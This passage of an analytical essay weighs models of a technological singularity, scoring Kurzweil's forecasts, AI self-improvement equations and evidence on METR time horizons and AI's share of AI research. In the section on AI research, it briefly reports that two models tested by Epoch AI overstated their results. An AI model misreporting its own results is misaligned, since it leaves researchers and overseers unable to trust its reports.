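If a shortage cuts output per person by 30%, the city can no longer maintain itself and starts to shrink. Smaller cities produce less per person, so output per person falls further and the city shrinks more. To avoid this, the city needs an innovation large enough to change the constants in its growth equation and start a new growth curve before resources run out.

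Each restart has to come sooner than the last. The time available is roughly proportional to N^(1−β), so with β = 1.2 it falls by 37% each time the population grows tenfold. If the city restarts after each tenfold rise, it has 125 years for the first cycle, then 79, 50 and 31. Infinitely many cycles fit into about 340 years. Restarting therefore only postpones the singularity, and the innovations converge on a date much as the milestones do.

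*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) extends the model to a civilisation so well connected that it behaves like one city. Such a civilisation burns out when it needs innovations faster than it can produce them, unless it deliberately gives up growth for stability. Wong and Bartlett suggest this might explain why astronomers see no signs of alien civilisations. They also argue that with β between 1 and 2 a civilisation could in theory meet every deadline forever, and that only a β above 2 imposes a hard limit. This is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people, but if each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, as in the example, any β above 1 imposes a hard limit.

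There is much less evidence for the growth equation than for the finding that large cities are more productive. Bettencourt and colleagues found successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth in New York's history, but that is only one city. If the same constants applied everywhere, large cities should always grow faster than small ones. In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) use global satellite data since 1975 and US census data since 1850, and find that large cities grow faster only in the early stages of urbanisation. Later, cities of all sizes grow at similar rates. The equation also assumes that every surplus leads to more people, although richer societies have tended to have fewer children.

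### What could tell these accounts apart?

The percentage growth rate of world output would be a better test than another list of milestones, because nobody has to decide which events count.

| Account | Expected growth rate | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve or lasting slowdown | Stays below its post-war peak and keeps falling | Decades of growth above that peak |
| New S-curves without long pauses | Steady or rising | A long slowdown across many technologies |
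| Ever faster restarts | Rises in waves that get closer together | Longer pauses without a collapse |
| Crisis | Breaks sharply from its past path | Gradual change past mid-century |

A burst of growth from AI in the 2030s would count against the idea that the slowdown since 1973 is permanent. But it would fit both Malkov's cycles and the city model, and only a second burst after a shorter pause would favour the city model.

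Milestones could still help test these forecasts if people agreed now on what counts as one. Modis's 2025 fit puts the next milestone 27 to 29 years after AI, about as long as the last gap, so his forecast of lengthening gaps can't be checked until the 2080s. Continued acceleration could be tested much sooner. If gaps shrink again by the old factor of about 2.1, starting from the 28-year gap before AI, the next three milestones should come around 2036, 2043 and 2046.

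## What have AI progress and Kurzweil's dated forecasts shown so far?

AI progress has sped up since about 2024, and AI does a growing share of the research that improves it. But the measurements don't show the ever-shorter doubling times that a singularity requires. Outside assessors found about half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 right and more than half of those for 2019 clearly wrong. Even so, his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible now than when he made it.

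### Kurzweil's scorecards

Kurzweil's 1999 book describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades, so people can check it point by point. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in early 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (meaning that they would come true within a few years) and only one simply wrong. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he later reviewed 147 of the book's predictions for 2009. He told Fortune in 2017 that 86% were correct and 78% were correct to the exact year, and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

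IEEE Spectrum objects that Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously. For example, he predicted that displays in eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because a few such systems existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, although a market survey projected that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

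Independent scores are much lower. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) collected 3,078 ratings of 105 predictions from 34 volunteers, and more than half of the predictions were rated strongly wrong. An earlier assessment found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong.

Part of the gap comes from predictions that make several claims at once. If a prediction makes three independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right only 51% of the time. A strict scorer will give a much lower mark than one who accepts predictions that are mostly right. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader says that misunderstandings also count against Kurzweil, since the misread version of a prediction is usually false.

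These problems affect both years, so they don't easily explain why the 2019 predictions did so much worse. The law of accelerating returns is supposed to make long-range forecasts possible, but Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate when they looked ten years further ahead. Another reader in *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done better on software, though some of those predictions came true late. One would expect nearly the opposite from a method based on hardware trends.

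Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029, still has three years to run. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported the objection that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such an AI. AI's recent mathematical proofs have greatly weakened that objection.

The 2045 forecast is harder to score because Kurzweil has changed the gain in intelligence he predicts. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are" and expects this expansion to be exponential, but gives no date.

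### When would self-improving AI reach a singularity?

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early mathematical answer in 1985, which Sandberg summarises. The model starts when machines first become about as good as people at research. C is the size of the research community, people and AI together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the money spent on AI each year, and a is a constant:

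$$\frac{dC}{dt}=Rx,\qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=aC.$$

The first equation means that money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives d²C/dt² = aC(dC/dt), which integrates to

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac a2(C^2-1)+R.$$

Once C is large, this is the hyperbolic law. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first. If R is 1, so that spending initially adds one research community a year, the singularity comes after about 4.5 years. If R is 0.1, it comes after 11 years, and if R is 0.01, after 21. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays it by only 17 years.

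Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make computing power grow at twice the percentage rate. In practice, researchers may duplicate each other's work, and ideas may get harder to find. We can include both effects by changing the second equation to

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=aC^\lambda x^{-\beta}.$$

A λ below 1 means diminishing returns to extra researchers, and a β above 0 means progress makes further progress harder. Dividing this equation by the first shows that x eventually grows as C to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). By the finite-time test, a singularity occurs only if λ is greater than β.

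Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find assume that λ is 1, so they measure the ratio β/λ. That ratio is 0.2 for computer chips, which would allow a singularity, but about 3 for the whole US economy, which would not. Spending is constant in this model, but reinvesting the gains could make growth explosive even at the economy-wide ratio.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) models AI as replacing its human engineers all at once. Let A be the level of AI and I the level of a human engineer. While people do the engineering, A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kIA. When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA².

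As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures A by processor speed, doubling every 18 months, and assumes humans are 100 times ahead. AI then catches up after ten years and becomes infinite about two years later, around 2032. A tenfold error in the gap moves the date by only five years.

The date depends much more on the returns to intelligence. If the second equation has the form kAⁿ, a singularity requires n to be greater than 1, and with n = 1.1 the final phase takes 22 years instead of two. In the earlier constants, n = 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

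The illustration also assumes that doubling a processor's speed is equivalent to doubling an engineer's ability, which is hard to defend. But Kendiukhov usefully concludes from the model that if AI takes over the engineering gradually, growth should rise above its exponential trend before AI fully matches human engineers.

### Is AI progress getting faster?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours.

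A shorter doubling time means growth has been faster than exponential over the whole period. But a single drop from seven months to 3.6 could be a one-time switch from one exponential rate to a faster one, whereas a singularity requires doubling times to keep shrinking.

Changes in the tasks also make the comparison less reliable. The next table combines the November figure with those from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

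| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, later tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (older models not retested) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| November 2026 trend | – | about 110 days |

Changing the tasks and, to some extent, the set of models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The November figure is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The clearest speed-up therefore happened around 2024, and these figures don't show another since. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which the November figure doesn't show either.

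Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model released two and a half months earlier had reached 5.3 hours. Taken literally, these figures give a doubling time of about two months, while the rise to 27 hours by November gives about eight months. The first estimate comes from a nearly exhausted set of tests, and the second compares results from different sets, so neither shows a real change of pace.

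The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

However, some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons grew through much of this easier range in 2024, which may have made progress look faster then. This can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because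 their horizons were already about an hour by then.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on the measure. An AI's time horizon could also be infinite even though its abilities were finite, if it could complete half of all tasks however long they were.

### Do hyperbolic curves fit AI data?

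The best-known curve of this type appears in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own research. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A commenter pointed out that the curve required four hours by the end of the year, which would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

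Another set of figures from 2025 seemed to imply a singular date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt did not fit a hyperbola, but if the doubling time kept falling by 50 days a year, it would reach zero in early 2028. On that trend, it should have been about 65 days by November 2026, but METR's figure was 110. The extrapolation has so far failed, although METR's figure averages over several models and might not reflect a very recent drop.

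A plain hyperbola can soon be tested. Its doubling time is always half the time left before it becomes infinite, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, it would become infinite around the end of June 2027. A gentler curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, would become infinite in late 2029. After one year, this curve would have risen about 14-fold, compared with tenfold for an exponential. That difference is smaller than the possible error in the horizons, so one more year of data probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two.

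Other tests suggest the speed-up is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It finds none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, though there is too little early data to rule it out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did.

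### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither company's figure can keep growing at this pace, because a share can't exceed 100%, and two more doublings would put Anthropic's above that limit.

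AI is much weaker at coming up with new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies at an 80% success rate. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those forecast in *AI 2027* are over 100 times both figures. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than test tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

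However, METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic concluded that its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress looks slower than the scenario on another measure.

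The estimate is hard to check. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published benchmark index gives a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 when METR includes other developers. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay shows that a one-off jump followed by a smaller speed-up of about 1.6 also fits the Anthropic data well.

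If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, AI must have increased the amount of research labour much more than twofold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If methods had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace on their own. If finding new methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling their pace with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase, because ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up.

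OpenAI's figures don't support a gain this large. If AI did 46% of researchers' work without taking any of their time, and the rest took as long as before, output per researcher would rise only 1.9-fold. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different companies and researchers can divide a failed task into smaller ones. But a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up almost everything researchers do.

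Cotra calls it "naive" to extrapolate from this doubling to superintelligence within a year. Such a short timescale can arise if the pace keeps doubling. At twice the old pace, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year. If the pace doubled again after every two years' worth, the next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that would take three months, and so on, and progress would become infinite in about a year. If the pace merely stays doubled, progress remains finite, and a single change of pace isn't enough to tell which is happening.

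Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this evidence strongly suggests AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the idea that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. The doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents large gains. Such a shortage could still appear later, which would lower λ in the model above, possibly below β.

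### Does this vindicate the law?

Rapid AI progress supports Kurzweil's general idea that technology helps build better technology, but it supports his explanation less well, because much of the progress came from higher spending rather than cheaper computing. In Epoch AI's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, higher spending on hardware accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

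Kurzweil could fairly reply that his second feedback loop includes spending, since useful technologies attract money. But hardware spending grew 1.9-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it more than 600-fold in a decade and can't continue for long. If it stopped growing and prices kept falling at the same rate, the performance of the largest systems would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months. AI could still find better methods quickly enough to compensate, but that would be a different feedback loop from the falling cost of computing.

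New methods have also contributed. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster trend to rising spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Part of this gain may be temporary, because developers can shift computing power from other training to reinforcement learning only until it takes up most of the budget. Davidson also attributes some of the recent speed-up to such methods making progress easier, rather than to greater research effort.

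If AI passes as human by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date that many experts thought far too early. But his success would be weaker evidence for his law of accelerating returns. Computing power per dollar has fallen well behind his formula, and the software did not come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. Vinge also expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, without relying on the law, and Modis counts AI as a milestone on a curve that he expects to slow down soon. If the law gave human-level AI by 2029 an 80% chance and a rival theory gave it 50%, success would multiply the odds of the law against that rival by only 1.6.
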